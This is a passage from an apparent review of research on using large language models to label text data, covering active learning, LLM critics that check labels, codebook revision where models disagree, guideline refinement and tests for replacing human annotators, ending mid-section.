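The most specialised test used Twitter posts about cybersecurity threats. BERT's F1 was 0.68 when its training posts were chosen at random, 0.72 when GPT-4 chose them, and 0.73 when GPT-4's prompt included the labelling guidelines. These gains may be slightly overstated because the researchers compared prompts on the same test data. The method is appealing for expert projects because the expert still supplies every label, so the LLM's mistakes affect only which items the expert sees.

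### Hate speech on TikTok

Active learning, which selects the examples to label, may not be worth the effort when model labels are cheap. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared it with labelling everything. The researchers collected 277,902 German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties and used Llama 3.3 to find the 25,974 that concerned immigration. The task was to identify hostility towards immigrants, as opposed to criticism of immigration policy.

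Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of these comments. Several workers labelled each of the 1,200 comments in the development and test sets, and their majority vote became the gold label. The other 3,800 comments were available for training, and each had one worker's label. GPT-5.2 labelled the entire collection. The researchers trained four small language models on different sets of labels and compared their F1 scores, averaged over the two categories.

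| Training labels | Cost | ModernGBERT | german-bert | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 human, random choice | $44 | 0.677 | 0.695 | 0.690 | 0.702 |
| 530 human, uncertainty rule | $44 | 0.703 | 0.714 | 0.706 | 0.704 |
| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.726 | 0.740 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $29 | 0.771 | 0.718 | 0.759 | 0.752 |

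For about a tenth of the price, the full set of GPT-5.2 labels gave better results than the human labels on three of the four models. The exception was german-bert, which did worse with 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels than with 3,800. Labels from Qwen3.5, an open model, gave results about level with human labels when the researchers used the full set. (The costs leave out a single payment of about $6 for the Llama filter.)

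The uncertainty rule in the table helped a little with human labels, by 0.002 to 0.026. With GPT-5.2's labels, the effect ranged from a gain of 0.019 to a loss of 0.026. Hakimi and colleagues tested four selection rules and found that none reliably beat random choice.

They think the Llama filter had already raised the share of hostile comments, which left less for active learning to improve. GPT-5.2 labelled 5,651 comments as hostile, which is 22% of the filtered collection but 2% of the original one. A random sample of 530 comments would contain about 115 hostile ones if drawn from the filtered collection and about 11 if drawn from the original, assuming the filter missed none. Active learning might therefore help more when the texts are unfiltered and the important category is rare, as in Unfair_TOS.

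The wording of the task also affected the labels. In a first trial with a single question, the crowdworkers' Fleiss' kappa was only 0.18. The researchers then split the task into two questions, asking whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. In the next trial, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49. The two-question version also improved GPT-5.2's labels. With 3,800 of them, F1 was 0.018 to 0.050 higher than with labels from a single-question prompt.

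GPT-5.2 labelled comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than the crowdworkers did, and all the other versions of the LLM annotators had a similar bias. Few comments were on this topic, so the overall scores barely changed, but a researcher studying attitudes to border control would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Classifiers trained on LLM labels were also more confident when they were wrong. When they were trained on GPT-5.2's labels, between 11% and 30% of their errors had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 2% to 14% when they were trained on human labels. A moderator who reviewed only the low-confidence cases would therefore miss more of the errors.

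### Would it work for expert tasks?

The human labels in the TikTok study were a weak baseline. A single crowdworker supplied each training label, and pairs of workers agreed with a kappa of only 0.47. A domain expert who relabelled 120 test comments had a kappa of 0.73 with the crowd's majority label. Training on labels from this expert, or on the majority label of several workers, might have closed or reversed the gap with GPT-5.2, but it would have cost much more.

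Other studies suggest that the answer depends on the task. *Applying LLMs to Active Learning* (2025) reports only small losses in accuracy when GPT replaced human annotators in the active learning loop for film reviews, news topics and toxic comments. In *LAUD* (2025), an LLM supplied useful training labels for classifying commodity names, and active selection raised precision by up to 12%. But for the more complex task of extracting opinions together with the product features they refer to, *LLM-as-an-Annotator* (2026) finds that training on expert labels still gave better results than training on LLM labels.

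Rouzegar and Makrehchi (2024), in *Enhancing Text Classification through LLM-Driven Active Learning and Human Annotation*, show how much results with an older model, GPT-3.5, can depend on the task. They trained on labels from GPT-3.5, labels from people, or a mixture in which people labelled the items where GPT-3.5 reported a confidence of 90% or less. The table gives F1 and cost after training on half of each dataset.

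| Labels | Film reviews | Fake news | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 only | 0.96 ($2) | 0.90 ($8) | 0.43 ($4) |
| Mixture | 0.98 ($1,874) | 0.99 ($2,157) | 0.83 ($1,354) |
| Human only | 0.98 ($2,116) | 0.98 ($7,045) | 0.84 ($3,725) |

The scores are probably too high overall, because the researchers removed difficult items from the validation data as training went on. Even so, GPT-3.5's labels were nearly good enough for film reviews and almost useless for film genres, where one film can have several labels. Its reported confidence was also a poor predictor of its mistakes. When people labelled only the films on which it reported 80% confidence or less, F1 for genres was 0.54. This approach cost $348, which implies that GPT-3.5 reported more than 80% confidence on about nine films in ten.

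None of these tasks needs a physician or a lawyer, so the studies don't show how expert labels and labels from a current LLM would compare in the same active learning loop on a task that does. The policy directives come closest. The best-known commercial models had a kappa below 0.3 with the expert labels on that task, so a classifier trained on the models' labels would probably have learned a different standard for which policies are related, and labelling 25,000 pairs instead of 1,000 would not have corrected that.

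LLM labels are more promising as training data where LLMs already agree closely with experts, as they did on the numbers in company reports. With labels that accurate, a classifier trained on a large, cheap set of them could well be better than one trained on a few hundred expert labels.

Before it spends most of its budget, a project can test whether a small set of expert labels or a large set of LLM labels trains the better classifier. It could have experts label a few hundred randomly chosen items, set half of them aside for testing, and train one classifier on the other half and another on the LLM labels. Lu and colleagues suggest starting the training with LLM labels and continuing it with expert labels. The experts could then concentrate on the items where models disagree.

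## A second model call that checks the first one's labels

Experts can also improve a model's labels by studying its mistakes instead of labelling more texts. Dunivin, Noori and colleagues did this in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), using 3,149 emails from the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software projects. New projects go through a mentored trial period, and senior members then discuss by email whether each has succeeded. The researchers wanted to know what reasons people gave.

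They used six categories: the health of the project's community, company involvement, fit with Apache's culture, compliance with its policies, the quality of mentoring, and technical and market appeal. GPT-4o read every email once per category, answered yes or no, and gave a short reason. On a test set of 120 emails that two experts had labelled, its F1 ranged from 0.74 to 1.00. One of the researchers then checked 60 positive labels per category from the full collection. Between 8% and 53% were wrong, depending on the category.

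### Why the test missed the errors

The researchers had deliberately enriched their early test data with positive cases, which makes a model's positive labels look more trustworthy than they are. Suppose a model finds 90% of the real cases and wrongly marks 2% of the other emails. If 500 of 1,000 emails are real cases, it marks 450 correctly and 10 wrongly, so 98% of its positive labels are right. If only 40 are real cases, it marks 36 correctly and 19 wrongly, so 65% are right.

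But enrichment explains only part of the gap. Three of the six categories were rarer in the test set than in a later random sample. Mentoring, which had the most errors in the audit, made up 7% of the test set and 4% of the random sample. That difference alone would have lowered its precision from 78% to about 67%, but the audit found 47%.

The test set also had very few examples of the rare categories. The published scores for mentoring correspond to nine positive labels, seven of which were right. With so few labels, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 94%.

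The researchers also changed the rules after the audit, so that an email had to use a criterion to judge the project, not just discuss the criterion. Some labels that failed the audit might therefore have passed under the earlier rule. This matters most for policy compliance, where emails often only discussed the criterion, and hardly at all for mentoring.

### Turning the errors into a critic

Dunivin and colleagues sorted the wrong labels into two types. In a misinterpretation, the model broke the category's definition. GPT-4o often did this with mentoring, even though the definition excluded emails that mention a mentor without describing the quality of the mentoring. In a meta-discussion, the writer debated a criterion without applying it, as when someone argues that Apache has no rule about the number of releases but doesn't say whether the project complies.

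They then wrote a prompt for a second call to GPT-4o, which they call a critic:

1. The critic receives the category's definition, the email and the first call's reason for its label.
2. It checks the reason for the two types of error.
3. For two categories, it also follows extra instructions based on errors in the audit. For mentoring, one of these is that the length of time someone has been a mentor does not show how good the mentoring was.
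4. It confirms the positive label or removes it. It never sees the negative labels.

An email can support a label in several ways, so the critic should remove a label only if none of the reasons for it holds up. Suppose someone writes, "I have mentored this project for two years, and the mentors have taught the team to run its own releases." The two years are irrelevant, but the second half of the sentence describes useful mentoring, so the label should stay. The prompt states this rule twice, the second time as "One error shall never negate a strong valid statement". Without the repetition, GPT-4o tended to report an error whenever any part of the reasoning was faulty, and it sometimes still did when the rule was repeated.

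An earlier version of the prompt used a rigid decision tree. The researchers replaced it with a short set of rules because the tree seemed to interfere with this overall check.

### How much the labels improved

The critic checked four of the six categories because the other two had few errors to remove. The first three columns of numbers, calculated from the published rates, show its effect on the 60 audited labels in each category. The F1 scores are the researchers' estimates for the whole collection.

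| Category | Wrong labels | Wrong labels removed | Correct labels removed | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentoring | 32 | 27 | 7 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Technical and market appeal | 28 | 21 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Fit with Apache's culture | 16 | 12 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Policy compliance | 12 | 7 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The gains range from 0.04 to 0.25 before rounding, and the two weakest categories improved the most. Precision for mentoring rose from 47% to 81%, although the critic also removed a quarter of the correct labels.

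The F1 gain for mentoring is probably overestimated. To estimate F1, the researchers combined the audit with a random sample of 150 emails, only about six of which were real cases of mentoring. The critic removed 57% of the mentoring labels in the audit, but only two of seven in the random sample. Combining the audit's precision with the random sample's low removal rate implies that the critic increased the number of correct labels, but it can only remove labels.

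A rough alternative is to assume that the first call found 88% of the real cases, as it did in the test set, and take everything else from the audit. F1 for mentoring then rises from 0.61 to 0.72, about half the published gain. For technical and market appeal, it rises from 0.66 to 0.81, close to the published gain of 0.18.

Both sets of figures may still overstate how well the critic performs, because the researchers wrote its prompt using audited labels that also counted towards its scores. One person did the audit and read GPT-4o's reasons while doing it, which could have influenced some judgements. A better test would use new emails labelled by someone who had not seen the model's reasons.

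### The limits of a veto

Suppose a collection contains 100 real cases. The first call finds 90 of them and wrongly marks 60 other texts. The second call then removes 45 of the wrong labels and 5 of the correct ones.

| | Correct positives | False positives | Missed cases | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First call | 90 | 60 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| After this critic | 85 | 15 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
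| After a perfect critic | 90 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The critic improves F1 a lot, but it cannot recover the 10 cases that the first call missed, and it wrongly rejects five others. If the first call had found only 50 of the 100 cases, even a perfect critic could not have raised F1 above 0.67.

Dunivin and colleagues therefore recommend a generous first call that includes borderline cases. Rewording the prompt can make a model include more cases. In *Decoding Complications*, which tested models on free-text entries in stroke registries, a revised prompt raised GPT-5.4's recall from 83% to 93% and lowered its precision from 95% to 92%. If a sample of the negative labels still contains many missed cases, a second critic can check the negatives and change a label when it finds at least one valid reason to change it. This costs more because there are more negatives than positives to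 check. On the Apache emails, only about 15% of the first call's labels were positive.

A veto can also do harm when most labels are already right. Only five of the 60 audited labels for company involvement were wrong. A critic with the same error rates as the one for mentoring would have removed about four of the wrong labels and 14 correct ones.

### Did the list of errors make the difference?

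Asking a model to review its own work often helps little. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, a self-refine prompt slightly lowered average accuracy. The prompt did not list the errors that people had found in earlier labels.

Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested an even more general instruction. They had three models from 2024 extract facts from 36 sepsis-related studies, then prompted them to find problems with their answers and improve them. For background facts, such as the study design, the share of error-free items rose by only one to three percentage points.

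Results for patient outcomes, such as deaths, were mixed. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 28% to 63%. In the first of three sessions, its main change was that it left out far fewer values. In the same session, out of 208 items, errors rose from 77 to 91 for GPT-4o and from 31 to 47 for Claude 3 Sonnet. A general review may help a model that has skipped part of the task, but it gives no guidance on a rule the model has misunderstood.

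Dunivin and colleagues' critic did have such guidance, in the form of a list of errors, which is a plausible reason for its success. However, they don't report comparing it with a critic that lacked the list. They also don't report testing the list in the first prompt, which might have achieved the same gain without a second call. The critic also had an easier job than a model that reviews everything, because it could only remove labels and worked on categories where many were wrong.

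*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a list of errors is not always enough. In the study, people examined 120 chains of reasoning that models had written for multiple-choice questions on American civil procedure. The most common type of error was misinterpretation, such as applying a legal rule incompletely. The researchers then added descriptions of the errors to several kinds of prompt.

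| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 53.7% | 63.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, with error types | 57.1% | 64.5% |
| Self-correction | 48.6% | 61.5% |
| Self-correction, with error types | 52.6% | 59.8% |

When the models corrected their own answers, Llama scored about four points higher with the list of error types, but Gemini scored slightly lower. For both models, self-correction with the list was still less accurate than ordinary step-by-step reasoning without it. The differences for Gemini amount to only a few questions. The list also described general faults, such as misunderstanding a rule, while the Apache critic had instructions about particular mistakes in particular categories.

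*AI Annotation Orchestration* (Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a second check can help without any list. GPT-5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 1,881 messages from tutors in online maths sessions, using 11 labels that included giving a hint, correcting an error and asking students to explain their thinking. Average kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.64 when each model checked its own labels against the same definitions and examples. It reached 0.44 when a different model did the checking, and some pairings made the labels worse.

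The first labels in this experiment may have been unusually poor. One researcher and Gemini had labelled every message to build the gold standard, and another person had settled their disagreements. Gemini's labels from that stage matched the finished gold standard on about 88% of the messages. Its unchecked labels in the experiment were much less accurate, so it could apply the definitions better than it did there. The second call may have recovered some of that lost accuracy. The gold standard could also have favoured the models, but Ahtisham and colleagues saw no sign of this, since Gemini's unchecked labels did not score much better than the other models'.

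### Sending doubtful labels to people

The Apache critic makes the final decision itself. A more cautious approach uses the checker only to choose which labels a person should review. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, describe a version in which an LLM labels each item and explains its choice, a separate verifier model scores the label, and people relabel the items with the lowest scores. The paper reports that the verifier could identify labels that were likely to be wrong.

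*ACT as Human* (2025) describes these three steps as typical of work that combines LLMs and people. Some systems use a second LLM as the verifier, while others rely on the probabilities the first LLM gives its own labels. A person can replace a wrong label with the right one, and recover a missed case if the verifier scores negative labels too. But as with the reliability index for financial labels, no one reviews wrong labels that have high scores.

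In a study of emergency stroke care, *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) used Llama 3 8B to extract facts such as a history of diabetes from the records of 1,166 patients in South Korea. After some automatic checks, the model reread the most relevant passages of each record and confirmed or corrected its answers. Accuracy rose from 75% to 86% at this stage, which still left 14% of the answers wrong. The model had no list of common errors for the second call, but it did have a new input, the passages selected by a search.

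Two clinicians then reviewed the doubtful records and a random sample of the others.

| Why the clinicians reviewed the record | Records | With an error |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual compared with earlier, validated records | 93 | 58 (62%) |
| No sufficiently relevant passage found | 14 | 11 (79%) |
| Random sample of the other records | 182 | 7 (4%) |

The warnings were useful, since records with one were far more likely to contain an error. But if 4% of the 1,059 records without a warning had an error, the system would have missed about 41 faulty records and flagged 69, which means it missed more than a third of them. Kim, Kim and Choi report that human review raised accuracy from 86% to 97%, but the clinicians found errors in only 76 records, or 6.5% of the total, and correcting those alone could not have raised accuracy by 11 points.

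In *LAMUS*, Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026) used GPT-4 to check human labels, such as fact, rule or analysis, on 4,042 sentences from Texas criminal decisions. The prompt defined the labels but did not list common errors, and GPT-4 saw one sentence at a time. It questioned 1,058 labels. Human reviewers, who read the sentences in context, found that 273 of those labels were wrong and the other 785 were right.

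If GPT-4 had been allowed to change the labels itself, it would have replaced almost three correct labels for every wrong one. Human reviewers made the decisions instead, and GPT-4's warnings led them to correct 273 labels while rereading only about a quarter of the sentences. Wang, Pobbathi and Chen estimate that 785 labels, or 19.4%, were wrong before the check. But 785 is the number of questioned labels that the reviewers judged correct, so the estimate looks like a mistake. The reviewers confirmed errors in 6.8% of the labels.

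### Checking the gold labels first

The closest medical parallel to the Apache audit is *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*. An LLM read hospital notes to find patients who lived in care facilities, and its labels for one group of hospitals included 21 false positives. The researchers sorted these by cause and found that six involved retirement or independent living facilities, and three involved a recommendation that the patient move to a facility in future. They used these findings to revise the original prompt instead of adding a critic, then tested the new prompt on patients from a different hospital system.

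In that second test, 35 of the model's apparent false positives turned out to be human errors. Similarly, in *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, 45 of the 83 GPT-5.2 labels initially counted as false positives were probably valid labels missing from the human reference. A critic built from either list of false positives without a second human check would have learned to remove correct labels.

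## Revising the codebook where models disagree

Listing a model's errors requires gold labels, and a new project has few of them. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), He, Zhou and colleagues instead had several models apply an early codebook to new texts and picked out those on which the labels differed most, since disagreement may come from a vague definition or a missing rule. Experts gave input on those texts only, and an LLM used it to rewrite the codebook. Active learning also selects items for experts, but it uses their labels to train a classifier.

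The texts were transcripts of online maths tutoring for students aged about 9 to 18 in the United States and Britain. Two experienced maths teachers with doctorates in the learning sciences had written a codebook of 29 "tutoring moves", such as giving a hint or asking for an explanation. Each tutor utterance gets one of these labels or "none".

Some codes differ only slightly. *Tutor Move Taxonomy* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "restating", which is repeating a student's words exactly, from "revoicing", which is putting them differently. Suppose a student says, "I took 4 away from both sides," and the tutor replies, "Right, you subtracted 4 from each side." The reply both rewords and confirms the student's answer, so an annotator needs a rule for choosing between "revoicing" and "correct feedback".

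From January to July 2026, the two experts labelled transcripts, discussed their disagreements and revised the codebook. This let He and colleagues compare the early codebook with the final one, using 4,032 labels that the experts had agreed on in the period between the two versions.

### Measuring disagreement

Six models from different companies, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied the early codebook to 6,595 other utterances. He and colleagues measured their disagreement on each one by normalised vote entropy:

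D = (−Σ p log₂ p) / log₂ n

Here p is the share of models that assigned a label, the sum runs over the labels assigned, and n is the number of models. Suppose three models assign "revoicing", two assign "restating" and one assigns "correct feedback". The shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the numerator is 0.500 + 0.528 + 0.431 = 1.459. Dividing by log₂ 6, which is 2.585, gives 0.56.

| How six models split | D |
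|---|---|
| All agree | 0 |
| 5–1 | 0.25 |
| 3–3 | 0.39 |
| 3–2–1 | 0.56 |
| 2–2–2 | 0.61 |
| All differ | 1 |

The score depends on both the number of competing labels and how evenly the votes split, so a 3–2–1 split scores higher than 3–3. The measure comes from a paper on active learning, *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 1999). D counts only votes, so it is 0 when all six models choose the same label, even if their confidence is low.

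To find the most disputed labels, He and colleagues averaged D for each label over the utterances where at least one model had chosen it, giving more weight to utterances where more models had. "Revoicing" had the highest average, at 0.64, and "correct feedback" had the lowest, at 0.19.

### Three ways to ask the experts

For each method, the experts worked on 12 labels with high, medium or low disagreement. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the revisions.

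- Editing proposed rules: GPT-5.6 Sol read disputed utterances with the six models' reasons and drafted a new entry for each label. The experts accepted, rejected or edited each part of the entry.
- Answering questions: GPT-5.6 Sol looked for patterns in the disagreements and wrote six questions about each label, such as what must be present for it to apply. The experts answered without seeing the transcripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol used their answers to revise the codebook.
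- Labelling with reasons: each expert labelled 60 disputed utterances and explained every choice, without seeing the models' labels. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the entries for the 24 labels the experts had used, with instructions to base every new rule on their reasons.

After the same six models applied each codebook to the test utterances, He and colleagues combined the six labels in eight ways, including majority vote, and averaged the results.

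| Codebook | Accuracy | Hours per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Early codebook | 53.4% | – |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 53.1% | 0 |
| Experts edited proposed rules | 53.7% | 0.9 |
| Experts answered questions | 60.5% | 3.0 |
| Experts labelled with reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 |
| Experts' final codebook | 57.8% | about 300 |

The figure for editing is the better of two versions, and the figure for questions is the best of four. Both were chosen on the test data, so they are slightly optimistic. The other three versions based on questions scored between 55.2% and 58.0%. Labelling with reasons had only one version.

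GPT-5.6 Sol could identify where the models disagreed but had to predict which models the experts would agree with, and editing its predictions barely helped. The experts' reasons helped most on disputed labels. For the ten labels with the most disagreement, F1 was 0.30 with the early codebook, 0.43 with the final codebook and 0.57 with the codebook based on labels and reasons.

### What the three hours leave out

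The 300 hours is each expert's estimate, made afterwards, of the time spent on the whole project, including labelling the test set. More importantly, the experts did the three-hour tasks after the six months were over, when they already knew how they wanted to settle most difficult cases. The experiment shows that experts can take about three hours to pass on rules they have already worked out, but working them out may still take months.

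It is also unclear how much the choice of disputed utterances mattered, because no experts labelled 60 random utterances with reasons for comparison. Some of the seven-point lead may come from GPT-5.6 Sol's writing and not from the experts' input, since its style may suit models better than that of a codebook people wrote for their own use. To test this, He and colleagues could have asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite the experts' final codebook, but they do not report doing so. The study covers one project with two experts, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each codebook once, so a second draft might have scored differently.

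### Automatic revision with and without expert labels

Automatic prompt optimisers rewrite a prompt repeatedly and keep the changes that seem to improve the results. Most need gold labels to judge whether a change helps. In a preliminary experiment, He and colleagues tried two optimisers using labels on which models agreed in place of expert labels. The first, APO, has a model describe what went wrong in failed cases and edit the prompt accordingly. The second, SPO, has a model compare outputs and judge which is better.

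On a separate set of 586 utterances, the early codebook scored 55.0%. After revision by APO it scored 51.2%, and after SPO 48.7%. People also find it hard to improve a prompt without gold labels. In *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025), only nine of 20 people had raised accuracy after four or more revisions.

Optimisers can do much better with expert labels. In *CALICO*, Yuan, Gu and colleagues (2026) used messages people had sent to AI companion chatbots, labelled for features such as how intimate a disclosure was. Average accuracy against one expert's labels rose from 58.5% to 61.5% with the optimiser OPRO, and to about 74% with two others, GEPA and MIPROv2.

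The two experts in that study agreed on the intimacy label for only 35% of messages, so Yuan and colleagues used another optimiser to tune a separate prompt to each expert.

| Prompt tuned to | Accuracy against expert A | Accuracy against expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A's labels | 75% | 41% |
| Expert B's labels | 51% | 71% |

The test had only 35 messages, but the differences are large. Much of what the optimiser learned was one person's reading of the codebook, so a project needs to decide whose reading it wants before optimising the prompt. In the tutoring result, part of the best codebook's lead may likewise reflect experts' personal habits, because the same experts gave the reasons that shaped the codebook and set the test labels.

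### Guidelines for disease names

Kim and colleagues raised GPT-4o's F1 for marking disease names from 0.36 to 0.58 by revising the guidelines in a process modelled on the training of a new annotator. GPT-4o annotated five sample texts, a program listed the differences from the gold labels, and GPT-4o, in a separate call, analysed the causes and revised the guidelines. In a second version, a human expert revised the guidelines using GPT-4o's analysis.

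Looser ways of scoring show where the errors were.

| Instructions | Exact phrase and category | Exact phrase, any category | Overlapping phrase, any category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Original guidelines | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Revised by GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Revised by the expert | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Even with the short prompt, GPT-4o found most of the disease names. Errors in where a phrase begins and ends, and in which of the corpus's four categories it belongs to, lowered its score far more than missed names did. The expert's revision scored higher than GPT-4o's own only because it led to more accurate categories. One category, "Modifier", covers disease names that describe another noun, as in "breast cancer families". Its F1 was 0.12 after GPT-4o's revision and 0.51 after the expert's. Applying it requires knowing grammar and a rule,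 not medical training. But the expert's revision did worse than the original guidelines on phrases that name several diseases at once, where F1 fell from 0.42 to 0.07.

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, the 2026 successor, automated the whole process with newer models. It added two collections of biomedical abstracts: BC5CDR, with chemicals and diseases, and BioRED, which also covers genes, genetic variants and species. The researchers used ten abstracts from each collection for revision and 100 others for testing. Each round had four steps:

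1. The model annotates the ten abstracts, and a program finds the most common type of error.
2. The model compares these errors with correct annotations and explains what separates them.
3. It turns the explanation into a general rule with exceptions.
4. It adds the rule to the guidelines, with instructions not to upset annotations that are already correct.

The rounds continued until F1 reached 0.9 or stopped improving. In one case, GPT-5 missed "microcephaly", "mental retardation" and "short stature" in a list of a family's features. It then wrote a rule to mark each condition in such a list, and these errors fell from seven to one in the ten abstracts. The new rule also led it to mark "copper accumulation", which the gold labels do not count as a disease.

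These results are for the NCBI Disease Corpus, the collection used in 2025. Both the short prompt and the revised guidelines were run with full reasoning.

| Model | Short prompt | Guidelines, less or no reasoning | Guidelines, full reasoning | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

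The original guidelines made the largest difference. They added 0.23 to 0.27 on this corpus but only 0.02 to 0.08 on the other two, perhaps because "chemical" and "gene" need less explanation than "Modifier". Reasoning helped every model on all three corpora when the model had the guidelines. Automatic revision mostly added 0.01 to 0.03, though GPT-5 gained 0.05 on BioRED. Only four of the nine gains from revision were statistically significant.

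Smaller models could not use the guidelines reliably. Llama 3 8B's score dropped from 0.10 to 0.07 when it received them and to 0.05 after they were revised. A clearer codebook also did not help two small models in the political science experiment by Nakamura and colleagues. GPT-5 with the original guidelines scored well above GPT-4o with the expert's revision (0.73 against 0.58), although the two were tested on different abstracts. A newer model may therefore be worth trying before an expert spends time rewriting the guidelines.

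### How much of the gap is convention

On the disease corpus, human annotators agreed at about 0.88. The original guidelines closed about two-thirds of the gap between GPT-5's short-prompt score and that level, and the automatic revision increased this to almost three-quarters. Most of the gap therefore came from annotation conventions missing from the short prompt. Annotators had already written most of these conventions down, and the revision added only a little to them.

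The tutoring project is harder to judge, because 35% of the labels still differed from the experts' under the best codebook. Some of these differences were not mistakes, because the experts had accepted more than one label for 6% of the test utterances, but only the first counted as correct.

The two experts also disagreed with each other. Their first labels differed on 336 of 825 utterances (41%) while they were developing the early codebook. Zhou and colleagues report that kappa between the experts rose from 0.65 to 0.78 after the scheme was clarified. Chance agreement is low with this many labels, so a kappa of 0.78 means they chose the same label about 80% of the time. If the remaining disagreements were then resolved in each expert's favour equally often, each expert's first label would have matched the final one about 90% of the time.

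By that rough estimate, labelling with reasons closed about a third of the gap between the early codebook's 53% and an expert's 90%, leaving 25 points. The remaining gap would probably be smaller if the expert had not taken part in the discussions, because they would not know the unwritten rules either.

General knowledge of teaching was not enough to settle the experts' disagreements. He and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o debate each of the 336 disputed utterances, giving each copy one expert's original label. The models agreed on the experts' final label in 52% of cases, or 59% of those in which they reached a decision. Newer models might do better, but some of the experts' decisions may have been choices between two reasonable labels, and a model could learn those choices only from the experts.

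A more detailed codebook does not always bring models up to human levels of agreement. In *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?*, Vanacore and Kizilcec (2025) had six models label what teachers said in maths classrooms. The highest kappa was 0.48 when the models were given only definitions. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.58 when given every example from the human annotators' manual, but the human experts had exceeded 0.90 with one another. The experts agreed too closely for ambiguity to explain that gap. The models did better on verbatim repetition, which is visible in the words, than on revoicing or keeping the whole class together, which require a judgement about the teacher's purpose. The human annotators may have learned to make those judgements in training, or the models may have been worse at interpreting the conversation.

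Testing other qualified people could help to separate these explanations. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose giving the model's instructions to two people who had no part in setting the gold labels. If people are wrong on a share h of items and the model on a share m, the method attributes h / (h + m) of the model's errors to the task. With people wrong on 15% of items and the model on 35%, that share is 30%. The formula may understate the task's share, because it attributes only half of the model's errors to the task even when people make as many errors as the model. Still, having two new experts label items with the best tutoring codebook would show whether 65% is a poor score or close to what the instructions allow.

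### Errors that all the models make

If all six models choose the same wrong label, D is 0 and no expert sees the utterance. The tutoring results suggest this could be common. For the ten labels with the least disagreement, which covered 2,151 of the test utterances, F1 was only 0.73 even with the best codebook. If F1 is roughly the share of correct labels, these ten account for about 590 of the 1,380 remaining errors, or more than two-fifths. The models will have disagreed on some of those utterances, so not all of these errors were shared by all six.

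In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) found clearer evidence in transcripts from one of the same tutoring companies. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 labelled the reason for each of 100 unsuccessful student answers, such as a slip in arithmetic or a gap in understanding. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between pairs of models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and the final human labels. Taking the models' majority label did not help, as its kappa with the human labels was 0.57.

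All three models diagnosed gaps in understanding too often. The human annotators labelled 21 of the answers as impossible to diagnose, while each model gave only nine or ten that label. In one transcript, the student's answer broke off mid-calculation, yet all three models diagnosed a gap in understanding. The two human annotators had agreed only moderately before discussion (kappa 0.59), so some of their final labels are debatable, but that does not explain why the models erred in the same direction. The codebook and prompt had already gone through about ten rounds of revision based on errors, and the prompt included 17 examples.

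Using stronger models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this happens more with more accurate models. Disagreement could therefore reveal a smaller share of the errors as models improve, so experts also need to label a random sample of the utterances on which the models agree. The tutoring experts took just under three minutes per utterance when they gave reasons, so labelling 60 more utterances would take each of them about three hours.

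## Statistical tests for replacing a human annotator

A model's score against gold labels isn't enough to decide whether it can replace paid human annotators, because people also miss the majority label, more often on some tasks than on others. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) tested models on ten datasets that several people had labelled. GPT-4o passed their test for replacing a person on one dataset even though it chose the crowdworkers' majority label for only 38% of the items, while the small model Mistral-7B failed on another where it chose the majority label for 78%.

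The two decisions differ because crowdworkers agreed with each other much less often on one task than on the other. GPT-4o chose among 16 possible relations between two words, such as "shark" and "sharp", a task on which two crowdworkers agreed only 33% of the time. Mistral-7B labelled the sentiment of restaurant reviews, on which two crowdworkers agreed 86% of the time. A fixed pass mark of 60% would have reversed both decisions.

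### The alternative annotator test

The test compares the model with one person at a time:

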